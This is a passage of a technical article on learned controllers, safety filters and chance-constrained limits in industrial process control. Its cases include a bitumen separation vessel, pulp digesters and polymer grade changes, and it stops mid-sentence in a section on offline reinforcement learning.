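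"Verifiable" in the paper's title refers to a test that engineers can run after training. A computer searches for a safe state and a proposed action for which the filter's output would take the plant out of the safe region. If even a pessimistic estimate of the worst case is safe, the filter is safe for every proposal. The test requires the plant's linear equations, so even a filter trained without a model needs one to be proven safe. It also assumes that the solver runs until its answer settles, which makes the filter somewhat slower. Yin and colleagues report no results of this test for the filters in their experiments, so the evidence for those filters comes from simulations.

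### Counting trips while a controller learns

A filter is most useful while a controller is still learning, because that is when it makes its worst mistakes. Soesanto (2024) measured those mistakes by counting trips in a University of Alberta thesis, *Digital Twin and Smart Automation for Bitumen Extraction Process*. The plant was a simulated vessel that separates bitumen, a heavy oil, from sand and water. The simulation used physical equations with parameters fitted to industrial data. The controller adjusted three flows to hold two quantities at their targets: the height of the boundary below the bitumen froth and the density of the waste at the bottom. A trip occurred if either went too far. Waste that is too dense, for example, can clog a pipeline.

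Soesanto compared a controller that started with no training and two that had practised first. One had learned to imitate a predictive controller from the equivalent of a year of simulated operation. The other had trained in a second simulator, a neural network fitted to the same data. All three then went on learning in the main simulation for the equivalent of five years:

| Preparation | Trips when learning alone | Trips with predictive control as a safeguard | Takeovers by predictive control |
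|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,591 | 11 | 12,085 |
| Imitation | 318 | 2 | 3,644 |
| Practice in a simulator | 95 | 0 | 1,556 |

Imitation cut the number of trips by a factor of 8, and simulator practice cut it by a factor of 27. Even so, 95 trips in five years is one every 19 days, which would be intolerable in a vessel that works best when its contents are calm. The practice simulator also probably matched the "real" plant more closely than it would match an actual one, since one was built from the other's data. A simpler form of imitation, which copied the predictive controller's action in each state, failed when targets and disturbances varied at random.

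The safeguard helped more than either kind of preparation. When a measurement reached an alarm limit, the predictive controller took over and brought the vessel back to normal. For the untrained controller, this cut trips by a factor of about 236. The safeguard is simpler than a predictive filter because it doesn't check for a way back before each action. Like a fixed trigger on the tank, it works only if the alarm limits leave enough time to recover from any state where the takeover might happen. The zero in the table is a rounded average with a spread of one trip, so some runs probably had a trip.

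### Why not let predictive control run the plant?

One objection to Soesanto's safeguard is that the plant already had a predictive controller good enough to back up the learned one, so it could have used that controller all the time. The same objection applies to any predictive filter. An engineer who can use a model to search for a way back to safety could give that search a production target and do without the learned controller.

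On the bitumen vessel, predictive control held the targets better. Its squared error was less than a third of the best learned controller's for the boundary height and a sixth for the density. The learned controller moved the flows about half as much in total and coped with changing ore without a new model, inferring the grade from densities measured in the vessel. The predictive controller needed different models for low, average and high grades of ore. With the low-grade model on high-grade ore, its time-weighted error in the boundary height was 19 times that with the right model. Laboratory results for the ore arrive only once an hour, so choosing the right model in time is difficult.

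In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) also found mixed results when a language model chose purity targets for a predictive controller every five minutes on a simulated distillation column. Compared with predictive control alone, adding the language model reduced the error to at most about a third when the column had to reach unusual targets, but made it about ten times as large when the column only had to reject disturbances.

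Rosenthal then added a check that simulated the effect of each proposal over the next 30 minutes and returned to the last accepted target if the simulation broke any of nine limits. In one set of tests, this cut the worst error from 11.5 to 0.8, still about twice the typical error of predictive control alone. In a larger set, 534 of the 590 interventions happened because the purity target lay exactly on a safety limit, so the check blocked even sensible proposals. The fallback is also weaker than a stored plan, because a target that was safe half an hour ago may not be safe from the column's present state.

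Adding a predictive filter to a learned controller loses much of the computing time saved, because the filter, like predictive control, has to solve a planning problem at every step. Speed is a common argument for learned controllers, and Soesanto's was ten times faster than predictive control. Wu and Drgoňa (2026) describe the same trade-off between speed and guarantees in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*. Engineers can calculate a predictive controller's answers in advance, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the plan and the number of limits. A neural network can approximate the answers much faster, but usually without the firm guarantee. Speed hardly matters for a plant that acts once a minute, because an ordinary processor can do the 2.6 million operations of the four-tank filter within milliseconds.

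A better reason to separate the two jobs is that a filter can use a cruder model. An engineer can protect the tank knowing only the fastest possible rise and the slowest possible outlet, while a predictive controller that runs it profitably might also need a model of how the level affects the product and the equipment downstream. Wabersich and Zeilinger likewise argue that finding a safe filter is generally easier than finding the best controller.

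Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that the filter need not reduce production in the long run. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action could take the plant out of its largest safe set. It therefore leaves safe controllers unchanged and makes all others safe, so the best performance achievable with the filter equals the best that any safe controller can achieve.

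The theorem has several conditions:

- the filter is perfect in this sense
- every run starts inside the safe set
- the plant and the rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded
- the same filter operates during training and afterwards
- the learning algorithm would find the best controller if given enough time

A fouling heat exchanger breaks the third condition, and hardly any plant has a perfect filter. Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated car in two driving tasks. One filter allowed an action only if a simulation showed that the car could still stop safely afterward. With this filter, there were no violations in training, and the final scores matched or exceeded those of unfiltered learning. A stopped car is safe, but the styrene tank and the unstable reactor described earlier have no equally simple resting state.

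Filtering affects how well a controller learns as well as what it can achieve. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that keeping a predictive filter in place during training eliminated violations, reduced the number of trials needed and produced a better final controller that switched back and forth less. A controller trained without the filter has not learned from its corrections and may keep proposing actions that the filter has to correct. Training with the filter has a drawback, mentioned in the previous section, when the filter turns several unsafe proposals into the same safe action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) finds that this does more harm when designers build the filter into the learning network than when they treat it as part of the plant.

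Some loss occurs because the filter considers too few options when it assesses an action. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review, notes that filters with a fixed backup manoeuvre assess each proposal only through that backup. On the tank, such a filter might open the outlet even though the learned controller was about to cut the inflow. Planning for safety and performance together avoids this. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports a safety rate of 80% for such a controller in trials on a real robot arm, compared with 40% for a filter and 30% for ordinary predictive control. A robot arm has to react far faster than most plants, so the ranking may not hold in process control.

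For a slow plant with a reliable model and a clear objective, predictive control alone is usually the better choice. A learned controller with a filter makes more sense where the plant's behaviour shifts with its raw material, or where engineers can predict danger more easily than profit. How much the filter restricts the controller depends largely on the error margin. If the tank's level never strays from the model's prediction by more than half a centimetre a minute, a filter that allows for a whole centimetre intervenes at 3.59 m when it could have waited until 3.62 m. Recovering those three centimetres requires a better model, which would also make predictive control more attractive.

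## The pulp digester: limits that hold with a stated probability

The safety margins in the previous section required a firm bound on how far the plant could deviate from its model. Engineers at a pulp mill would struggle to give one, because wood chips cook differently depending on the species, the season and the part of the tree. They can instead accept that the process will sometimes cross a limit, and state how often.

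### A cook that takes hours

*An Approach for Feedforward Model Predictive Control of Continuous Pulp Digesters* (Rahman, Avelin and Kyprianidis, 2019) describes a digester as a pressurised cylinder 50 to 80 metres high. Wood chips enter at the top with white liquor, a solution of sodium hydroxide and sodium sulphide. They soak at 115 to 125 °C and then cook at 150 to 170 °C as they sink. Near the bottom, cooler wash liquor slows the reaction.

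The mill's main measure of quality is the kappa number, which shows how much lignin remains. Digester models commonly calculate it as

kappa = (lignin as a share of the pulp) / 0.00153

so a kappa number of 30 means that about 4.6% of the pulp is still lignin. Pulp with too much lignin clogs screens and needs more bleaching chemicals. If the cook goes too far, the liquor damages the cellulose, which weakens the fibres and leaves less pulp from the same wood.

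Operators correct the kappa number mainly through the cooking temperature. In a standard formula, the speed of cooking is proportional to e^(43.2 − 16113/T), with T in kelvin, so one extra degree at 165 °C speeds it up by about 9%. But the measurement at the outlet comes four to six hours after the adjustments at the top, according to *A Review on the Modeling, Control and Diagnostics of Continuous Pulp Digesters* (Rahman, Avelin and Kyprianidis, 2020). The review also cites an estimate that differences between chips cause 30 to 40% of the variation in the process. In a mill that makes 1,000 tonnes a day, a change in the wood may leave about 200 tonnes of wrongly cooked pulp in the digester before anyone measures the first of it.

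### What an estimate does to a limit

A soft sensor shortens the wait by estimating the kappa number from temperatures, flows and liquor strength. Researchers at the University of Oulu and Metso Automation (2005) studied two industrial digesters and predicted the outlet kappa number before the chips reached the cooking zone, early enough to change the temperature.

The accuracy of digester models varies widely. Rahman and colleagues (2019) checked a physical model against two weeks of data from a mill in Gävle, Sweden. The model's error was mostly below 5%, or 1.5 units at a kappa number of 30, but for about a day the chip-flow sensor gave impossible negative readings and the estimate drifted from the measured value. *Adapting an existing batch pulp digester model for use in continuous digesters*, a University of Pretoria project, reports an average error of 7.88 units for a South African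 digester, later reduced to 2.87.

Suppose the kappa number must stay below 30 and a controller holds the estimate at exactly 30. Even if the estimate is right on average, the real value will be above the limit about half the time. The controller therefore has to aim lower. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average absolute error of 2.87 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.6, so the controller must hold the estimate at about 24 to keep 95% of the pulp below 30. With an average absolute error of 7.88, it would have to aim for about 14.

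In practice the estimate also moves around its target. If it does so with a standard deviation of 1.5, independently of the sensor's error, the combined spread is

√(1.5² + 3.6²) = 3.9

The margin grows only from 5.9 to 6.4 units. The sensor accounts for nearly all of it, so a better sensor would reduce the margin a lot and steadier control very little. These calculations assume that the errors average out. If the soft sensor reads two units low all day, all that day's pulp will be two units too high.

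### Learned models in simulators and in mills

Mills set the kappa target below the upper limit by a margin that depends on how much the process varies, so steadier control is worth money. In *Control of continuous digester kappa number using generalized model predictive control*, Gilbert and Allison (2024) report results from a working digester in Western Canada. They deliberately disturbed the process and fitted a simple model, with one delay and one time constant, to its response. They then tuned the predictive controller to tolerate a 50% error in the delay. The controller reduced the standard deviation of the kappa number by 40%.

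Their trials also suggested that raising the target by one unit increases pulp yield by 0.3 to 0.5%. If the standard deviation fell from 2.5 to 1.5, for example, the margin that keeps 95% of the pulp within the limit would shrink from 4.1 units to 2.5. The mill could then raise its target by 1.6 units and gain about 0.5 to 0.8% in yield.

Joseph Kwon's group at Texas A&M University has tested more elaborate models on simulated batch digesters. Shah, Choi and Kwon (2023), in *Achieving Optimal Paper Properties*, ran a detailed simulator under 750 sets of conditions and trained a neural network to copy it. The simulator takes 10 to 15 minutes per run, too long for a controller that acts every 10 minutes, while the network takes seconds. On 100 test runs, the network accounted for 99.5% of the variation in the final kappa number. In a simulated 80-minute cook, a predictive controller that used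 the network brought the kappa number close to its target of 90, a value suited to cardboard.

The 99.5% measures how well the network copies the simulator. The simulator's predictions came close to published laboratory results for two kinds of wood, with a predicted kappa number of 52.6 for date palm (measured 54) and 10.8 for pine (measured 10.6). For eucalyptus it predicted 11.4 when the measured value was 8.7, an error of 31%. According to the printed figures, these comparisons used a sodium hydroxide concentration of 12%, while the network's training data covered 50 to 92%, so they provide little evidence of the simulator's accuracy in the range where the controller used it. The controller also received a new kappa measurement from the simulator every ten minutes, which a mill could not easily provide.

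Other simulations address the missing measurements and the imperfect models. *Multiscale modeling and control of Kappa number and porosity* (2019) controls a batch digester using an estimate of its state. *Offset-Free Koopman-Based Model Predictive Control of a Batch Pulp Digester* corrects for the difference between plant and model, and reaches the target kappa number even with an extra disturbance.

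Simulations can also make a new controller look better than it is. Rahman and colleagues tested predictive control on their model of the Gävle digester and found an average kappa error of 0.38, which fell to 0.13 when the controller also received a measurement of the lignin in the incoming chips. They report an error of 6.19 for manual control, but they calculated it by replaying the operators' recorded adjustments in the simulator. The mill had no lignin data, so the researchers made up a regular rise and fall in the wood's lignin. The operators had been responding to different wood, which probably accounts for part of the large error.

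Few of the advanced methods had reached mills by 2020. The review found many studies of nonlinear predictive control for digesters but no clear evidence of its use online. It also describes a mill that switched off its predictive controller for chip column height after six months because the kappa number had become more variable.

### One moment or a whole run

A chance constraint can apply to each moment separately, like the formula in the first section, or jointly to a whole run. Let g(x) be the amount by which the process exceeds a limit, so that g is the kappa number minus 30 in the example above, and a value of zero or less is acceptable. If α is the tolerated probability of a violation, the joint version for a run of T steps is

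Pr(g(xₜ) ≤ 0 for every t from 1 to T) ≥ 1 − α

With several limits, the joint version requires all of them to hold at every step.

Suppose a run has 12 steps and the limit holds with 99% probability at each one. If violations are independent, the chance of a clean run is 0.99¹², or 89%. If they always happen in the same few runs, the chance is 99%. In the worst case, no two violations ever fall in the same run, and the chance is 88%. With two limits there are 24 requirements, and the chance could be as low as 76%. An engineer who wants 99% for the whole run, and knows nothing about how violations cluster, has to divide the 1% allowance among all 24 requirements, so each must hold with about 99.96% probability.

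Violations in a digester tend to cluster, because slow changes in the wood affect many consecutive measurements. With 96 measurements a day, each with a 99% chance of staying within the limits, the chance of a day without violations would be 38% if the measurements were independent. The real figure is probably much higher, since one bad delivery of chips could cause most of a month's violations.

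A continuous digester also runs with no natural end point. If each day has a 99% chance of passing without a limit violation, independently of the others, the chance of a full year without one is only 2.6%. A joint guarantee for a continuous plant therefore has to cover a stated period, such as a shift or a day.

### Tightening the limit until enough runs pass

In *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) train a controller to meet a joint chance constraint. They use back-offs, margins that make the limit stricter during training than it is in reality. If the real kappa limit is 30 and the back-off is 3, the training penalises anything above 27. A mill does much the same by hand when it sets its kappa target below the limit.

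The difficulty is in choosing the size of the back-off. If it is too small, too many runs will break the real limit, and if it is too large, the plant gives up product for nothing. The algorithm searches for the right size by simulation:

1. It trains a neural network controller with no back-offs. The reward falls in proportion to any violation.
2. It simulates many runs with this controller. For each limit and each step, it calculates how far a high percentile of g lies above the average. This distance is the first estimate of the back-off.
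3. It multiplies the back-offs for each limit by a scaling factor, retrains the controller and simulates 1,000 new runs. From the share of clean runs, it calculates a lower confidence bound on the true probability.
4. It compares the bound with the required probability, chooses new scaling factors and repeats the third step until the two nearly match.

Suppose that at one step the average kappa number is 28 and 99% of runs stay below 32. The first estimate assumes that this distance of 4 stays the same, so moving the average down to 26 should keep 99% of runs below 30. But a controller trained with the new limit acts differently, which changes the spread, so the estimate needs correcting. Each round requires training a new controller, so the researchers use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical curve to the results so far and picks the most promising factors to try next. Their tests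 needed at most 13 rounds.

Like those in earlier sections, the penalty in this method is only an incentive to stay within the limits. The stated probability comes from counting the runs after training that stay within them.

### Learning the worst violation still to come

Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, apply back-offs to Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the future reward Q(x, u). They train a second network, G(x, u), to predict the worst violation in the rest of the run:

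G(x, u) ≈ the largest value of g from now until the end

They call this quantity an "oracle". When the level in the previous section's tank is 3.80 m and the outlet is shut, the level is 20 cm below the 4 m limit. The oracle's value would be 5 cm above the limit, because the level will reach 4.05 m even if the outlet starts opening immediately. The researchers obtain the training values by simulating complete runs and checking what happened after each step.

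At each step, the controller then searches for the action that gives

the largest Q(x, u), subject to G(x, u) + b ≤ 0

where b is the back-off. After training, Broyden's method, a standard way of solving equations when their slopes are unknown, adjusts b until simulated runs meet the limit often enough. Both Q and G are learned estimates, so the inequality alone guarantees nothing.

Neither study tested its controller on a digester. Both simulated the production of phycocyanin, a blue pigment, by microbes that grow in light. Each controller sets the light and the nitrate feed 12 times during a batch. The nitrate concentration must stay below 800 milligrams per litre, and the pigment must not exceed 11 milligrams per gram of microbes. Pan and colleagues also simulated a reactor that fills gradually over a four-hour batch. Its main reaction produces heat, and its temperature must stay below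 420 K (147 °C) for safety.

| Simulated process and study | Required share of clean runs | Without back-offs | With back-offs | Product lost through back-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment, known equations (Petsagkourakis and colleagues) | 99% | 51% | 100% | 2% |
| Pigment, model fitted to data (Petsagkourakis and colleagues) | 95% | 24% | 97% | 11% |
| Pigment, oracle method (Pan and colleagues) | 99% | 18% | 99% | 2% |
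| Reactor, oracle method (Pan and colleagues) | 90% | 56% | 91% | 22% |

Without back-offs, all four controllers often broke a limit, because the most profitable operation lies close to that limit. In two of the pigment tests, back-offs fixed this with little loss of product. The third pigment controller lost more, probably in part because of uncertainty about the statistical model it trained on, which was fitted to only eight simulated batches. The reactor lost over a fifth of its output, although its target was the least demanding.

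Pan and colleagues also conclude that their controller handles limits better than nonlinear predictive control, which broke a limit in 53% of the pigment runs and 66% of the reactor runs. But the predictive controller planned with average values and had no back-offs, so we would expect it to cross a limit about half the time whenever it ran close to one. Earlier researchers had added back-offs to predictive control, and the pigment test comes from one of those studies. The comparison is good evidence for back-offs but provides little evidence on whether reinforcement learning is the better way to use them.

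The learned controller did decide faster on the reactor, in 0.03 seconds instead of 0.4. That hardly matters when decisions are 24 minutes apart.

### What 1,000 clean runs can support

Clean simulations put an upper bound on the violation rate in the same way as trouble-free hours in a plant. If a controller breaks a limit with probability p in each independent run, the 95% upper bound on p after n clean runs solves

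(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 1,000 runs, p is 0.3%, so a thousand clean simulations support the claim that fewer than about three runs in a thousand break a limit. Supporting a claim of one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 clean runs.

Petsagkourakis and colleagues use the exact version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also works when some runs fail. In their first test, they wanted 99% confidence that at least 99% of runs were clean. With 1,000 runs, the controller passes only if no more than two have violations, so it has to do noticeably better than 99%. A larger sample would reduce this margin.

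The evidence in the oracle study is weaker. Its violation rates come from 400 runs, so a rate of 1% means about four violations. The upper bound at 95% confidence is then 2.3%, more than twice the target. *Constrained Q-Learning for Batch Process Optimization*, a conference paper on the pigment test, adds that the researchers tuned the back-offs for each limit separately, for simplicity, rather than for the joint constraint.

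Repeated testing also weakens the bound. If each round had a 1% chance of passing an inadequate controller, 13 independent rounds would have up to a 12% chance of passing at least one. The search makes such mistakes more likely because it looks for controllers that only just pass. The remedy is to freeze the final controller and test it once more on fresh runs, as Kushwaha and Biron did with their safety filters.

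Running more simulations gives a more precise estimate of how often the simulated process stays within the limit, but it cannot correct an error in the simulator. Suppose simulated kappa values have a standard deviation of 1.5, and a margin of 3.5 units keeps 99% of them below the limit. If the real average is two units higher than the simulated one, only 1.5 units of the margin remain, and 16% of the real values will exceed the limit.

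One partial check is to train on one model and test on another. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) trains a controller on a fitted statistical model and tests it on a separate process that represents the real one. The results differed slightly, which the paper attributes either to the sample of 500 runs or to small differences between the model and the process. Such a test can reveal that a controller depends too heavily on one model, but it will not show the effect of a disturbance missing from both.

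### From runs to years

A probability per run means little until it is multiplied by the number of runs:

expected violations per year = runs per year × p

The pigment batches last 240 hours, so one vessel completes at most 36 a year. If p is 1%, the vessel would break a limit about once in three years. The reactor's batches last four hours. A plant that runs four a day completes 1,460 a year, so the same 1% would mean about 15 violations a year. The 9% that Pan and colleagues achieved would mean about 131.

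If the reactor's trip were set at 420 K, nearly all of those violations would stop production. A trip that failed once in 200 demands would leave the reactor too hot and unprotected about once every 18 months. The section on safety standards assumed one demand every ten years for the cooling loop. To keep to that rate here, p would have to be below 0.007%, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 44,000 simulations without a violation.

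Showing by simulation alone that a violation happens only once in 10,000 years would take 44 million runs without a violation. At 0.03 seconds per decision and ten decisions per batch, the controller's share of the computing would take about five months on one processor, or a few days on a cluster. The obstacle is therefore the simulator's accuracy rather than computing time.

### Pulp quality and rare disasters

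A probabilistic limit makes sense for the kappa number. A worst-case guarantee would have to cover the most difficult wood that might ever arrive. With a standard deviation of 1.5, a margin of three standard deviations is 4.5 units, compared with 2.5 for a 95% limit. By Gilbert and Allison's estimate, the extra two units would lose the mill 0.6 to 1% of its yield every day, to prevent an outcome it can usually correct with more bleach. The mill also measures the kappa number constantly, so if 10% of its pulp exceeds the limit instead of the expected 5%, it will know within weeks and can widen the margin.

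That check is unavailable for rare disasters. A plant can't observe a once-in-10,000-years event often enough to correct its estimate, so the estimate depends on the far end, or tail, of the simulated distribution, where small errors have large effects. If the real spread is 10% wider than the simulated one and both follow a bell curve, a violation rate of 1% becomes 1.7%, but a rate of one in a million becomes nearly eight in a million. Real disturbances may not follow a bell curve at all. The pigment simulations, for example, varied the starting concentrations and a few growth constants but did not include a stuck valve or a failed sensor, which are more likely causes of an accident.

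A chance constraint also ignores the size of a violation. A reactor that reaches 421 K and one that reaches 500 K both count as one failed run. A joint constraint likewise counts a slight excess of nitrate the same as any other breach. Engineers can reduce this problem by setting several limits with different probabilities. For example, a mill might allow 5% of its pulp above a kappa number of 30 but only 0.1% above 35.

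Worst-case guarantees also depend on an untested assumption, because somebody has to choose the range of disturbances. But a wrong range is easier to notice than a wrong probability distribution, which one unusual measurement seldom disproves. If engineers assume that cooling never falls by more than 20%, a single measured fall of 25% proves them wrong. A digester needs both kinds of limit. The limit on lignin in the pulp should hold with a stated probability, while a trip and a relief valve should limit the pressure in the vessel.

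## Polymer grade changes: building limits into the network's shape

Besides adding safeguards around a learned controller or measuring how often it fails, engineers can restrict the form of the network so that some errors are impossible, whatever data it learns from. Makers of control software for plastics plants tried this early because polymer reactors keep moving between operating points, and the model has to give sensible predictions during these transitions.

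### From one plastic to the next

One reactor usually makes many grades of the same plastic. Polyethylene for large containers needs long molecular chains, while polyethylene for thin-walled tubs needs shorter ones that flow easily into a mould. The melt index measures how easily the molten plastic flows. More hydrogen in the reactor ends chain growth sooner, which raises the melt index. In a grade change, the plant adjusts hydrogen, temperature and feeds to a new recipe without stopping. Until the old material has washed out, the product meets neither grade's specification, and the company usually has to sell it at a discount.

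*Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control* (Piche, Keeler and colleagues, 1999) describes a Chevron reactor in Texas that made 230,000 tons of polyethylene a year and changed grade every few days. Each change used to take several hours. If a six-hour change happened every three days, about 8% of the output, or 19,000 tons a year, would be off specification. Planners try to run grades with overlapping specifications one after another, but *Evolution of an Industrial Nonlinear Model Predictive Controller* reports that they often can't.

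The process gain also changes during a grade change. Some gains at the Chevron reactor varied by a factor of ten or more. A correction that exactly removes an error at a gain of 1 would overshoot by nine times that error at a gain of 10. *An essential evolution in nonlinear polymer production control*, a 2003 industry paper that promotes a controller for grade changes, calls these changes the most dangerous procedures in a polymer plant apart from start-up and shutdown.

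### The 2003 case against neural networks

Neural networks can fit such changing gains, and by 1999 the software company Pavilion, where Piche and colleagues worked, had used them in more than 50 industrial controllers. In *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network* (2003), Turner and Guiver of AspenTech, a rival supplier, gave ten reasons why nobody should use neural networks in a control system that directly affects a plant. Five of the reasons concern errors in the model, and two concern the cost of data and retraining. In the other three, Turner and Guiver ask why engineers put up with software that needs so much protection.

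The errors come largely from the shape of the network's units. Many networks use tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. Suppose a model with a single unit predicts the melt index as

10 + 8 tanh(h)

where h is the hydrogen flow on a suitable scale. At h = 0 the gain is 8, so a controller that wants to raise the melt index by 0.4 increases h by 0.05. At h = 3 the curve is almost flat and the gain is only 0.08. If the controller divides the change it wants by the gain, it now increases h by 5, a hundred times as much.

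Turner and Guiver's statement that a gain of zero makes the controller's response infinite holds for a controller that simply divides by the gain. Many predictive controllers, including Pavilion's, also penalise large moves, so they move too little when the gain is close to zero. With equal weights on the squared error and the squared move, the controller at h = 3 would raise h by only 0.03, and the predicted error would fall by less than 1%.

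A reversed gain is worse. A single tanh unit always slopes the same way, but a network adds up many units, some with negative weights. For example, take

y = tanh(x) − 0.5 tanh(3x)

This function rises from −0.26 at x = −1 to 0.26 at x = 1, so it could fit a few measurements from a valve that raises y. Between those points, at x = 0, its slope is −0.5. To raise y by 0.1 from there, a controller using this function closes the valve by 0.2. If the true gain is +0.5, y falls by 0.1 and the error doubles, so the controller closes the valve further. Turner and Guiver add that an existing training method penalised wrong gains but checked for them at only a small sample of the possible inputs.

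Networks also fail outside their training data. The melt index model above can never predict more than 18. If the plant has only made grades up to 16 and a customer orders one at 25, the model will predict that no amount of hydrogen can produce it. Predictive control can also go outside the data when each individual setting is familiar. If operators have always raised two flows together, a plan that raises only one creates a combination that isn't in the data.

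The two remaining errors are less obvious. A network trained to predict an output may not have the right slopes, and Turner and Guiver show one whose slope reflected where the training data lay rather than how the process behaved. Gains that look reasonable separately can also cause problems in combination. Suppose two inputs, u₁ and u₂, change the melt index by u₁ + u₂ and the density by u₁ + 1.01u₂. To raise the melt index by 1 without changing the density, the controller has to move u₁ by 101 and u₂ by −100, even though every gain is close to 1.

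### Limits on every slope

Turner and Guiver's remedy, the bounded derivative network, starts from the slope. Suppose a tanh network describes the slope of the model instead of its output:

dy/dx = a + c₁ tanh(b₁x + d₁) + c₂ tanh(b₂x + d₂) + …

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the slope always lies between

a − (|c₁| + |c₂| + …) and a + (|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

The model itself is the integral of this expression. The integral of tanh x is log cosh x, a smooth curve shaped like a rounded V, so

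y = constant + ax + (c₁/b₁) log cosh(b₁x + d₁) + (c₂/b₂) log cosh(b₂x + d₂) + …

An engineer can require during training that the lower limit on the slope stay above 0.1, for example, and the upper limit below 2.1. The weights alone determine both limits, so they hold for every input value, including values far from the training data. If the network has several inputs, each has its own pair of limits. The calculated range may be wider than the network's actual range of slopes, but this is harmless because the actual slopes still lie inside it.

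Turner and Guiver illustrate the idea with

y = log cosh x + 1.1x

Its slope is tanh x + 1.1, which stays between 0.1 and 2.1. It is about 0.105 at x = −3, 1.1 at x = 0 and 2.095 at x = 3. To raise y by 0.4, a controller must therefore always increase x, by between 0.19 and 4. Far from the centre the curve is almost straight, so the model extrapolates along a line instead of levelling off. This extrapolation may still be wrong, but its error is bounded if the plant's slope stays within the same limits. Two units beyond the last measurement, for example, the plant's y must have risen by between 0.2 and 4.2.

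The engineer has to supply the limits. Liu and Sharma's *Model-Predictive Control of Polyolefin Processes* gives an example in AspenTech's software, where the user first allows the gain from hydrogen to melt index to be anything from 0 to 10,000. That fixes the sign but little else, and a minimum of zero still permits a nearly flat model. Narrowing the range to 0 to 100 more than halves the fitting error, from 0.022 to 0.010. The wider range includes every model the narrower one allows, so the first training run must have stopped short of the best fit, and limits can evidently help training as well as safety.

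### Vendors' results and a user's report

On industrial polypropylene data, Turner and Guiver's network predicted the melt index from the hydrogen flow, accounting for 93% of the variation (R²). The modelled gain declined smoothly as hydrogen increased, as chemists would expect. Turner and Guiver also report that Aspen Apollo, a controller built on the network, was running a polyethylene plant in Gelsenkirchen, Germany. The plant's owner, SABIC, credited the controller with faster transitions, higher throughput and less off-specification material, but the paper gives no before-and-after figures. The grade changes plotted in the paper are simulations, in which the downward change is about 50% faster than the upward one because a reactor loses reactants faster than it can build them up.

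The paper claims over 30 applications in polymer production worldwide. This shows that customers bought the method, but the count comes from the method's seller. Turner and Guiver are also among the inventors on AspenTech's patent, *Computer method and apparatus for constraining a non-linear approximator* (Guiver, Lines and colleagues, 2012).

"Never" is hard to defend given Pavilion's record. Piche and colleagues report that their neural-network controller had run at the Chevron reactor for two years, halved the average transition time and the variance of the melt index, and ended unscheduled shutdowns. They, too, were selling a product. Their controller also had gain limits, applied from outside the network. It calculated the gain at the start and end of each grade change, let the user bound both values, and interpolated between them, so it never used a gain outside the user's bounds, even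 if the network's gain was outside them. Limiting the gain this way can make it inconsistent with the network's predictions, a conflict that a bounded derivative network avoids.

The most useful account comes from a customer, Dow Chemical. Rahul Bindlish's *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of an Industrial Polymerization Process* (2014) describes a line of seven polymer reactors. Laboratory results arrived once or twice a day, product quality took two to seven days to respond to a temperature change, and gains varied by a factor of up to 20. A controller with a bounded derivative network had run continuously since October 2012. Dow trained the network on about 50,000 cases from a detailed chemical model, so limiting the gain did not remove the need for data. The engineers also checked that the network's slopes had the same sign as the chemical model's throughout the operating range.

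### Correct gains and a reactor out of control

Fixing the sign of a model's gain helps only if the plant's gain has that sign everywhere, which is not the case in Dow's ethylene oxide reactors. Adding a chlorine compound to these reactors first raises the share of ethylene that becomes the desired product and then lowers it, and the most profitable point is the peak. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for a Process with Steady-State Gain Inversion* (2020) explains that the peak shifts with temperature and catalyst age, and that control becomes unstable when the model and the plant have gains of opposite sign. A controller whose model could only slope upwards would keep adding chlorine beyond the peak. Dow's controller instead estimates where the peak is, and it has been in use since October 2018.

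Even correct limits don't ensure that a controller settles. Suppose the true gain g and the model's gain m both lie between 0.1 and 2.1. The controller corrects a fraction f of the error at each step and waits for the plant to settle. An error e then becomes

e × (1 − fg/m)

If the controller tries to correct the whole error (f = 1) using a model gain m of 0.1 when the true gain g is 2.1, an error of 1 becomes −20. The error is certain to shrink only if fg/m stays between 0 and 2. The gain limits allow g/m to be as high as 21, so they guarantee that the error shrinks only if f is less than 2/21, or about 9.5%. If the model's gain had the wrong sign, fg/m would be negative and the error would grow however small f was.

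A correct gain also doesn't guarantee that the plant stays within its limits. In the invented reactor from earlier sections, one degree of cooling lowers the next temperature by exactly one degree. Even if a model has exactly that gain, the reactor can still run away at 166 °C under full cooling, because the safe set depends on whether a large enough move exists, and the gain only describes the effect of a given move.

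A slope limit can contribute to such a guarantee when it is applied to the controller and combined with other evidence. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) trains a network to imitate a robust predictive controller that already has safety and stability guarantees. A network whose output cannot change quickly cannot have a large error between two closely spaced test points, so the paper uses a slope limit to derive conditions under which the two controllers never differ by more than a set amount. If the predictive controller can tolerate differences up to that amount, its guarantees also hold for the network.

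### Learning from recorded grade changes

AspenTech's network learns a model of the plant, and a predictive controller then chooses the actions. Plants have years of records of what operators and controllers did during past grade changes. Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller on these records without new trials. This avoids dangerous experiments and the need for a simulator, but it also removes the usual way of discovering mistakes.

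Suppose the records from one state contain two coolant moves, with long-run values of 5 and 6. A value network might overestimate the value of a larger, untried move as 9. A learner that picks the highest value would then choose that move, and the records contain no outcome that could correct the estimate. The error also spreads to earlier states, because their estimates depend on this one.

Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, test two ways around this at Imperial College London and Shell. Behaviour cloning ignores values and imitates the recorded actions, good and bad alike. Implicit Q-learning estimates values only for recorded actions. It first learns a benchmark value V for each state, treating an estimate that is too low as nine times as serious as one that is too high, so V leans towards the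 better recorded outcomes. It then imitates the records selectively, giving each action the weight

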